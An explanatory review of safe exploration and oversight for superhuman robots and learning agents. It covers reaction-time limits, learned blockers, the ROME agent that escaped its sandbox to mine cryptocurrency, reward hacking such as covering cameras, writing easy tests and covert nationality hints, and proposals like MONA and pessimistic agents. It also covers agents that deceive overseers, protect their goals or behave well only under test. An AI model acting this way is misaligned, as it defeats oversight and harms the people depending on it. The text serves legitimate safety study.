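A supervisor can block a dangerous action only if they have time to see it coming, and some robots are already too fast for that. In April 2025, a racing drone from the Dutch university TU Delft beat three former world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. A neural network trained by RL sent commands straight to the drone's motors, and the drone reached 95.8 km/h (26.6 m/s). However, tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reports that a human champion narrowly beat an AI drone in January 2026, so the best human pilots can still compete.

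Table tennis robots have improved just as quickly. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes matches between the company's robot arm, Ace, and eight professionals with current or recent world rankings. Between February and April 2026, Ace beat seven of them at least once, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano, but never beat the eighth. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

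### Less time to intervene

According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), an elite player takes about 230 milliseconds to react, and Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds. A supervisor judging whether a movement is dangerous needs longer than a player who only has to hit a ball. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with Pong, each judgement took 0.8 seconds. The table shows how far different machines would move in each of these times at constant speed.

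| Moving part | Speed | Distance in 0.23 s | Distance in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest Class I arm | 0.25 m/s | 6 cm | 20 cm |
| Ace's racket when it hits the ball | 11.5 m/s | 2.6 m | 9 m |
| Ace's racket at its fastest, between shots | 19.8 m/s | 4.6 m | 16 m |
| TU Delft's drone | 26.6 m/s | 6.1 m | 21 m |

Ace's reach is about 3.6 metres from side to side, so its racket can't travel 16 metres in one direction. But in 0.8 seconds the racket could get to almost any point within that reach, so a supervisor with a stop button could do little to protect someone standing there.

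People often make up for slow reactions by anticipating what will happen. Hirano found this hard against Ace, which moves into position early, stops, and only then hits the ball. Hirano also couldn't tell from the robot's behaviour whether it was under pressure, though players can often tell this about a human opponent. A supervisor looking for early signs of trouble might have similar difficulty.

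Automatic safeguards cope with speed much better than human supervisors do. Every 32 milliseconds, Ace's software plans the next piece of movement and a way to bring the arm to rest afterwards, then checks both for collisions. The checks take about 1.5 milliseconds. Such a filter still needs a correct model of whatever the robot might hit.

Sony AI also kept most of Ace's mistakes away from people. Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, and the first people to play against it wore helmets, pads and glasses. The company removed some of this protection only after testing the robot and obtaining safety certification. Still, the project shows that skill and physical power can increase together. To beat professionals, Sony AI retrained Ace with a larger neural network and fitted more powerful motors to two of its joints.

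### Dangers that nobody listed

Filters and cost functions can only prevent harms that someone has described. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that experiments with ways to mop and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. The mop and the socket are each fairly harmless, so the designers would have to think about the combination. A workbench with 10 objects has 45 pairs, which someone could review in 45 minutes at a minute each. A kitchen with 300 objects has 44,850 pairs, which would take about 19 working weeks. Other dangers involve three objects or depend on the order in which the robot uses them.

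Designers could try to cover unforeseen dangers with one general rule, such as a penalty for changing the robot's surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* explains why such rules are hard to write. If the penalty depends on how much the room has changed since the robot started, the robot has a reason to stop people from changing the room. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But they would then have to define "nothing" for a robot carrying a heavy box, since stopping might make it drop the box.

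Another option is to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions can control what happens. By this measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for one bit, the same as a desk lamp's switch, because each gives the robot only two choices.

As a robot improves, it can also enter conditions in which engineers never tested their models. Ace's developers didn't discover that their simulator overestimated air resistance on very fast shots until Ace began to play stronger opponents. The real ball flew farther than the simulated one, and Ace merely lost some points as a result. But a filter with a similar error might misjudge how far a robot would slide after braking from a speed it had never reached.

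*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an older example from industrial control. Simple controllers such as thermostats had worked for years without surprises. Engineers then introduced adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the machine they control. Some of these ran smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. While everything was stable, the controller received too little information to keep its estimates accurate, so they drifted until it lost control. The problem arose only on the real machine, so designers couldn't have predicted it. The Pong agents that learned to avoid a danger and then forgot about it failed in much the same way.

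### A software agent that left its sandbox

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a software agent that caused harm during RL that its developers hadn't anticipated. The agent, ROME, is a language model that writes and runs code. It practised in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its programs from affecting anything outside. But a firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers.

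The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attack, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals in several training runs. When the developers compared the firewall's records with their own, they found that the violations happened during episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. ROME had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks required neither.

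*Let It Flow* attributes this behaviour to side effects of RL. That may be right, but the incident alone isn't enough to separate the effect of RL from that of the model's earlier training on code, or to tell whether mining helped ROME earn any reward. The evidence about detection is clearer. The developers found out from a general-purpose firewall, which didn't depend on anyone predicting what this agent would do. Nobody noticed the behaviour from the training curves, and a cost function written for programming mistakes would probably have recorded nothing.

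Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that AI at the time could do harm only with the power people put directly in its control. ROME's developers had given it more power than they realised, because its sandbox was less isolated than they assumed. An engineer could make the same mistake with a robot arm by estimating the damage it could do from its mass and speed alone, when its policy can also run code on the factory's network.

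### Finding gaps in a safeguard

A better learner is also more likely to find gaps in the safeguards its designers wrote. The Road Runner agent took 16 million frames to escape its Blocker, and a more efficient learner might need far fewer.

Suppose a learned blocker misses dangerous approaches to a person's hand only when they come from one unusual angle. If the arm approaches from all angles equally often, the blocker stops 999 out of 1,000 dangerous approaches. But if the unusual angle also saves time, RL will favour it, and eventually nearly every dangerous approach will get through. The blocker has not changed, but its error rate was measured under the old policy and no longer applies.

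Williams and Yampolskiy point out that an agent that gets an impossibly high score this way is doing what its designers specified and doesn't "know" that it is breaking the rules. Preventing it from doing so always reduces its reward, so it still has an incentive to find another gap after designers close the first.

Random testing is a weak defence because it rarely finds the failures that an optimiser would search for. If a gap appears in one out of ten million random situations, 100,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately searched for conditions that made a trained agent fail, and found failures that random testing would almost certainly have missed.

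A weak robot's good record is also little evidence that a stronger one will behave well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for a room free of messes and might switch off its own vision to avoid finding any. An agent may need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way, so the problem may not appear until the agent is capable enough to cause serious trouble.

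Physical limits, such as the weak motors of a Class I arm, are the least vulnerable to this kind of search, although a better policy may do more harm with the same force. Learned blockers are more vulnerable because they learn what is dangerous from examples, and a strong optimiser may find situations that the examples don't cover.

Human supervisors have a similar weakness. Cohen and colleagues think the best option is to let a person block dangerous actions, if that person can be trusted to recognise them. But they believe that in many complex environments, some very dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out or recognise them as dangerous. A superhuman robot is especially likely to try such sequences because it does its job in ways that people don't.

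Success can weaken supervision too. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how organisations with good safety records become complacent, while their staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. A supervisor who has to stop a robot arm every ten minutes will probably keep watching it, but once the arm has needed no help for a year, the factory may give the supervisor other work.

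### Exploration that serves the agent's own goal

An agent that plans can decide what to investigate. In 2019 and 2020, Hubinger and Shah debated what safe exploration would mean for such an agent. Shah distinguished exploration within an episode, which helps with the current attempt, from exploration across episodes, which provides data for later attempts. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 explored within an episode when it checked a certain monster's remaining health, which had varied at random during training. Exploration across episodes comes from an algorithm written by people, such as one that adds random noise to a robot's commands.

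Engineers can easily turn down the noise, but exploration within an episode is harder to remove because the policy relies on it to do the task.

Hubinger's main worry was that an agent explores to pursue the goal it has learned, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Suppose an agent trains in small mazes that always have a green arrow at the end, and learns to look for green arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it will explore efficiently until it finds the arrow. It has no reason to try the end of the maze too and find out whether its designers wanted it to go there instead. Better exploration therefore makes the agent more capable without correcting its goal.

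The same could happen to an arm that gets its reward when a camera system recognises a finished circuit board. If the arm has learned only to pursue a pass from the camera system, it might test which lighting makes an unfinished board pass, and it would have no reason to check whether the board works.

Hubinger and Shah disagreed about how far such an agent would look ahead. Hubinger expected an agent with a fixed goal to welcome changes that made it better at pursuing that goal, and therefore to explore for the benefit of future episodes without being encouraged to. Shah replied that deep RL rewards a policy only for what happens within the current episode, so the policy wouldn't learn to make sacrifices for later ones. Hubinger revised his argument to accept that people normally have to encourage exploration across episodes, but he suspected that an agent aware of its training might be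 an exception.

Shah's point is reassuring about a robot arm that starts afresh after every attempt, but less so about a robot that keeps learning while it works. Someone who worked on Safety Gym predicted that episodes would eventually become obsolete, because humans learn without them. Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of exploration would then be harder to tell apart.

### Whose accident is it?

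Researchers usually say that safe exploration aims to prevent accidental mistakes. Shah thought this description made sense for present systems but not for powerful ones, because it judges mistakes from the perspective of an engineer outside the system. Hubinger thought the description was wrong even for current research, which he saw as an attempt to make exploration across episodes interfere less with earning reward.

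Hubinger considered two definitions of an accident and found a problem with each. If an accident is anything the engineers didn't intend, preventing accidents covers most of AI safety, and exploration is only a small part of it. If an accident is something the agent didn't intend, preventing accidents just means making the agent more competent. If a robot arm disabled its emergency stop to finish more parts, that would not be an accident under the second definition, because the arm would have done what it was trying to do.

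Constrained RL relies on engineers to label unsafe events correctly. They can do this for collisions and falls. But if an agent understands the consequences of its actions better than the engineers do, some of its most harmful actions may look acceptable to them, and the cost function will assign those actions zero cost.

### Interfering with training

Christiano's low-stakes bound assumes that people can retrain an agent soon after it goes wrong. That assumption fails if the agent can control what people find out. Suppose a training program rewards a robot arm for each finished part, as measured by a counter, and penalises it for each collision that a camera records. If the arm happens to block the camera with a box, it can work faster without being penalised for collisions. RL will then reinforce blocking the camera, and retraining won't reduce collisions that are missing from the data.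 This can happen even if the arm doesn't understand its training, as long as it can move the box.

An agent that did understand its training could interfere in a less visible way. RL can reinforce an action only after the agent has tried it, so an agent that preferred to keep its present goal could avoid the behaviour its trainers hoped to reward. Hubinger's argument is a reason to expect this, because an agent with a fixed goal wouldn't want to acquire a different one. But Shah's objection applies here too, because an agent that cares only about the current episode has no reason to protect its goal in later ones.

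The low-stakes setting also requires that the agent can't take resources from the people in charge. ROME took resources on a small scale when it diverted hardware from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. There is no sign that it was trying to influence the training, but the developers still had to discover the diversion before they could correct it.

### What thorough exploration would lead to

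The theorem by Cohen and colleagues, that a sufficiently thorough explorer ends up destroyed or incapacitated, might seem to prove that very capable agents can't explore safely. It depends on four conditions:

- The agent is certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it then is, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- It learns in one continuous run, and nobody resets its surroundings.
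- The real environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever.
- A recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed way of acting would destroy the agent within a set number of steps, with at least some fixed probability.

If all four hold, the agent will eventually be destroyed with probability 1. The proof doesn't depend on what destruction means, so it works for any other event too. For example, an arm controlled by such an agent will eventually crush a technician's hand unless the opportunities to do so stop, perhaps because someone puts up a permanent fence.

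Cohen and colleagues chose such general conditions so that the result would apply to advanced agents in the real world. They suggest that progress in AI might solve problems such as self-driving car crashes, but that the problem they identify is fundamental.

The first condition is extremely demanding, though, and ordinary robots don't meet it. For example, a robot whose chance of taking a random action falls in proportion to the time it has been running may never learn about something that is visible only very rarely. The theorem therefore doesn't cover today's robots, partly because they explore poorly.

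A much more capable agent could fall outside Cohen and colleagues' theorem by deciding that some experiments are not worth the risk, which they consider reasonable. The theorem is a strong argument against building an agent that has to try everything, but it doesn't show that capable agents in general will explore recklessly.

### How capability could make exploration safer

A more capable agent could learn from far fewer mistakes. The Safety Gym contributor who expected episodes to disappear repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, an arm that needs 100,000 attempts to learn a task will have about ten accidents. An arm that learns the same task in 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of having any.

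It could also start with knowledge of what is dangerous. Kosoy's example with two possible worlds shows that no agent can avoid a trap without prior knowledge. But a robot policy built on a model trained on text and video may already contain a lot of knowledge about knives, gas taps and hands. Even a little knowledge can be enough, as in the example of the tiger and the book about tigers.

A capable agent could weigh a test's expected gain against its expected loss. Suppose an arm could try a faster movement that has a 30% chance of saving the factory $2,000, so the expected gain is $600. If the test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury that the designers count as a $5 million loss, the expected loss is $5,000. An agent that makes this calculation won't run the test while someone is nearby, but one that explores at random might. Shah argued that people need to restrain an agent's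 exploration only if they doubt its ability to judge the value of information correctly.

These are good reasons to expect fewer accidents from clumsiness or ignorance. But getting better at a task doesn't necessarily make a robot better at avoiding harm. *MonoRace* (2026), a paper on TU Delft's drone, reports that the drone finished only third in a race with three other autonomous drones, although it flew more than twice as fast as the slowest of them. The paper attributes this result to the drone's inability to avoid collisions. Its developers had left out collision avoidance because they designed the drone to race against the clock or a single opponent.

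The calculation also depends on how heavily the arm's reward function penalizes injury. If an injury counts as a loss of only $100, a 1 in 1,000 risk is an expected loss of 10 cents, and the arm would accept it for a test worth $600. Better predictions wouldn't change that decision, because it already accounts for the risk.

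## What methods are proposed for training superhuman agents?

Cost functions and filters require designers to list the dangers, which they can't do for an agent that understands the world better than they do. Most proposals for training such an agent therefore use people's knowledge in other ways, such as having the agent copy a careful person or rewarding only plans that a person can follow. Other proposals change how the agent weighs risks, and the strictest proposal is not to train certain agents at all. Much of this work is theoretical, and none of the original papers and essays reports a test on a physical robot.

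### Asking for help

Kosoy used two worlds to show why traps defeat learning. In each, one action is safe and the other ruins everything, and the agent can't tell which is which. Kosoy's solution, delegative RL, adds an advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates, which means watching the advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. The agent can then solve the two-world problem by delegating once, because the action the advisor takes must be the safe one.

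In larger problems, the agent starts with a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action can't lead into a trap. If not, the agent usually delegates to the advisor.

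An agent trained this way can become far better than its advisor. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the advisor finds the best action 10% of the time at each. The advisor would complete the task perfectly once in a hundred billion billion attempts, but the agent could learn to do it almost every time. But it wouldn't discover a technique that no advisor would use, because it takes only actions that it believes the advisor might take.

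Kosoy proved that the agent's average loss shrinks as it plans further ahead. Leaving out constants, a planning horizon 10,000 times as long cuts the average loss per step to a tenth and needs only ten times as many delegations. But the constants are very large. One factor in the worst-case bound is the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the horizon exceeded a trillion steps, or about 3,200 years at ten steps per second.

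Kosoy's proof also requires a finite number of states, whereas a robot with a camera hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. Plaut and colleagues removed this requirement by assuming that what is safe in one state is probably safe in a similar one:

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if the agent takes action a in state s, π(s) is what a human mentor would do in s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between states s and s′. The constant L sets how quickly knowledge about one state becomes unreliable as the distance to another state grows. For example, if the mentor has shown a robot arm how to move when a technician's hand is 30 cm away, the same movement should be nearly as safe at 29 cm.

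The agent uses an ordinary algorithm to predict the mentor's action. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar state, and otherwise asks for help. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's average loss compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero, even if some mistakes are irreparable.

The number of requests can still be very large. If the state is described by n numbers, the number of requests over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 requests when n is 1, and about 420,000 when n is 7, which is enough to describe the joint angles of a seven-joint arm but not its surroundings. The theorem also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it doesn't guarantee superhuman performance, whereas Kosoy's can.

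*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that an agent allowed to ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment that suggests how hard that decision is in practice. An agent learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. By the end of training, it collected the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

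The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when. Some elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. In the two best methods, which were simple, the agent asked either when its preferred action had a low probability or with a fixed probability at every step. The fixed-probability method mostly caught agents that had been playing for a long time without success. That delay is acceptable in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm, but a robot arm heading for the wrong object might injure someone long before it ran out of time.

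Language models did better at a related task. Researchers told 12 models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average safety score rose by 0.40 and their helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut notes that the improvement may have come simply from reminding the models about safety. Quitting is also easier for software than for a robot that is halfway through lifting a patient out of bed.

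Critics object that an agent with the wrong goal would avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this, but intends the method for training agents rather than for catching those that already have the wrong goal. An agent that is unsure what its designers want has a reason to ask them. This reply depends on the agent staying unsure, and the CoinRun agent showed little sign of uncertainty when it ran past the coin.

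Plaut and a colleague have also studied agents that cannot ask anyone for help. These agents explore outward from familiar situations and use a safe fallback, such as doing nothing, when a situation is too unfamiliar. The proof assumes that danger increases gradually with unfamiliarity. This is not true when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because loosening its grip slightly more can break the cup.

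### Assuming the worst

An agent can also avoid untried dangers by planning for unlikely but harmful possibilities. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold β, then picks the plan whose worst outcome across those models is best.

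Suppose a robot arm assigns 90% probability to a model in which a fast swing is harmless and earns a reward of 1, and 8% to one in which the fast swing injures someone and earns 0. A slow swing earns 0.6 in both. The remaining 2% is spread over other models. An ordinary agent swings fast, because the expected reward is about 0.9. With β at 95%, a pessimistic agent considers both main models. The worst case is 0 for the fast swing and 0.6 for the slow one, so the agent swings slowly.

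A very pessimistic agent would hardly explore, so it sometimes defers to a mentor, who acts in its place. It defers when the mentor might earn much more than the agent would in its own worst case, or when all the agent's plans have a worst case of zero reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring approaches zero.

The safety theorem doesn't require anyone to describe the danger. For any event that has never happened, such as the arm crushing a hand, there is a model of the world that matches the real one except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. This model fits all past observations as well as the true one does. If the agent considers this model, every plan that leads to a crushed hand has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

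The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the probability of the imagined model divided by that of the true one. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, the designers need a β of 99.99999% to keep the risk below 1%. If the agent first watches the mentor long enough to raise w to 0.5, a β of 99.995% is enough.

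With this method, a mentor only has to avoid carrying out a dangerous plan, which is less demanding than recognising one, as a supervisor must do when blocking.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism discourages tampering with the reward. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward depends on what a camera records or on whether its operators are satisfied. An ordinary agent might cover the camera to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would expect little reward for covering it, because in one of its models reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, and they would be unhappy.

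The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an extremely pessimistic arm might not try a harmless new grip until the mentor had used it. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it gives no protection against a kind of injury that the mentor has already caused while controlling the arm.

Cohen and Hutter expect agents with less extreme pessimism to outperform people, who often miss patterns that are almost certainly real. They proved this only for a toy example, in which the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a coin and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Calculating the agent's choices is impractical except with very simple sets of models. A robot would need an approximation, and the theorem might not hold for the approximation.

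### Rewarding one step at a time

A robot that blocks a camera to hide its collisions gives up a little time now for more reward later. Ordinary RL reinforces this because it credits the first action with the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team at Google DeepMind that developed it included Rohin Shah. The two methods choose an action a in state s differently:

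ordinary RL: maximise r(s, a) + E[all later rewards]

MONA: maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a)

A(s, a) is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful action a in state s will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer understands why each step helps. For example, the agent has no incentive to move a box in front of the camera unless the overseer thinks that is a good idea.

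Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its programs scored well on its own tests and badly on better ones. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.
- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on them from the summaries alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. With ordinary RL, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
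- An agent in a small grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could collect the reward twice.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that grid-world agents trained by ordinary RL cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

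Real overseers are imperfect, so Heath also replaced the perfect one with classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so they may have had too little practice to learn either the task or how to cheat.

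Whether the agent cheats also depends on how the overseer judges its actions. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the cheating returned.

MONA doesn't prevent harm that takes only one step, so designers have to make each step too small to do anything unacceptable. This is difficult for a fast robot. A person couldn't judge ten commands per second, so designers would have to use longer steps or a learned overseer like Heath's.

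MONA also doesn't make exploration safe. In experiments by Farquhar et al., agents trained with MONA still tried multi-step cheating, but training didn't reinforce it. That is good enough for a program, but a robot that tries a harmful plan once may already have hurt someone, so it would still need a filter or weak motors.

MONA probably limits performance as well. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think these systems can do too little harm to justify the lost performance. They propose it for agents whose cheating people could no longer detect.

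### Forbidding some actions outright

If a reward function gives injury a finite penalty, an agent can accept an injury for a large enough gain. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes agents that can't make this trade. They first compare actions by how far each would violate their duties, such as the duty not to kill, and use reward only to choose between actions that tie.

Barrington argues that this prohibition would make exploration safer. An agent would lose almost nothing by never finding out what an act such as killing many people leads to, because such an act is extremely unlikely to be the best option. The prohibition would also protect people if an agent had learned something harmful from an inaccurate simulator. And if an agent concluded that it should kill millions of people, it would be much more likely to have the wrong goal than to be right.

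Almost every action carries some risk of killing someone, so a ban on any such risk would stop a robot from doing almost anything. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation. Suppose a death counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.001. A movement with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone then rounds to zero, so the agent can make it if the reward is high enough. A 1 in 1,000 chance still counts as a violation.

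But 100,000 movements, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, would cause about ten deaths. Barrington recognised this problem and suggested rounding more finely as an agent takes more risks. If the agent rounded its total risk instead, it would have to stop after about five such movements. A robot that works all day would therefore need either a far lower risk per movement or a much larger allowance for total risk.

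The agent also has to estimate these risks correctly. If it has never learned that a hidden hand might be behind a workpiece, the prohibition won't stop it. Barrington is mainly concerned about loopholes. An agent forbidden to kill people might make their lives so miserable that they killed themselves. A capable agent would look for such loopholes, so designers would have to define its duties precisely and reliably train it to follow them. Barrington offers a philosophical argument and a mathematical model but no experiments, so it isn't clear that training can produce such an agent.

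### Letting people adjust the reward

In 2025, RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that agents should learn mainly from long periods of their own experience rather than from human data. Rewards would come from measurable results, which for an agent helping someone get fit might include heart rate and sleep. People's feedback would change how much each measurement counted.

Silver and Sutton expected people to correct bad rewards gradually. If an agent began to produce too many paperclips, people could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Engineers already do this with small robots, as Smith and colleagues did when their A1 robot learned to dive forward. With a more powerful agent, this works only if people notice the problem in time and the agent doesn't stop them from correcting it.

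Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this leaves the main problem unsolved. An agent can earn people's approval by helping them, but also by deceiving or pressuring them, and it gets better at all three as it becomes more capable. Engineers' usual cycle of spotting bad behaviour and changing the reward may therefore work well until the agent can hide the behaviour.

Byrnes did see an advantage in continual learning, because an agent that keeps learning soon becomes familiar with each new situation by experiencing it. Byrnes made exceptions for irreversible actions and for states that the agent deliberately avoids. These exceptions include the worst accidents a robot could cause.

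In the discussion, a reader asked what people should do if the world changed faster than they could edit the reward. Byrnes suggested that designers might give agents humanlike social and moral drives and accept whatever values the agents developed, much as each generation trusts the next. Byrnes offered this as possibly the least bad option, not as a worked-out plan. The reader objected that people can trust the next generation because later generations have always been able to repair its mistakes, but advanced AI could make some mistakes permanent.

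### Not building the agent

Michael Cohen, who designed the pessimistic agent with Hutter, later supported a much simpler safeguard. In a 2024 *Science* article, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Such an agent might secure its future reward by preventing people from interfering with it.

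They doubted that testing could show such an agent was safe. An agent that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended, and a test that gave the agent a real opportunity to take control would be dangerous.

The proposal depends on regulators identifying these agents before developers finish them, and on governments enforcing the rule widely enough that developers can't move elsewhere. It would also give up any benefits the agents might have brought. Robotics may lose fairly little, because an arm that only plans how to seat the next memory card doesn't need a long planning horizon, though a robot that runs a factory for months might need one.

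### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What the agent can still try | Who must know what is dangerous | Physical-robot test in the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative RL | Actions it believes the advisor might take | The advisor, well enough to avoid traps | No, proofs only |
| Asking for help in unfamiliar states | Actions the mentor has taken in similar states | The mentor | No, proofs and software experiments |
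| Pessimism | Plans that look good in every model it considers | The mentor, well enough to avoid the danger | No, proofs only |
| MONA | Anything, but training reinforces only steps that earn immediate reward or approval | The overseer, who judges each step | No, two language-model tasks and a grid world |
| Absolute prohibitions | Anything not forbidden | The designers, who write the prohibitions, and the agent, which estimates the risks | No, a conceptual argument |
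| Rewards that people adjust | Anything | The people who watch the agent and correct its reward | No, though engineers have corrected rewards on small robots |
| Not building long-term planners | Nothing, because developers don't build it | Regulators, who decide which agents are too dangerous | Not applicable |

The first three proposals offer the strongest guarantees, but they need a person who can already operate the robot safely. That requirement is reasonable for a slow arm but much less so for a machine such as Sony AI's table tennis robot, whose racket can move at nearly 20 m/s. A person controlling it remotely might hit someone before noticing them, so a mentor might have to demonstrate at low speed. The demonstrations would then contain no examples of how to move safely at full speed.
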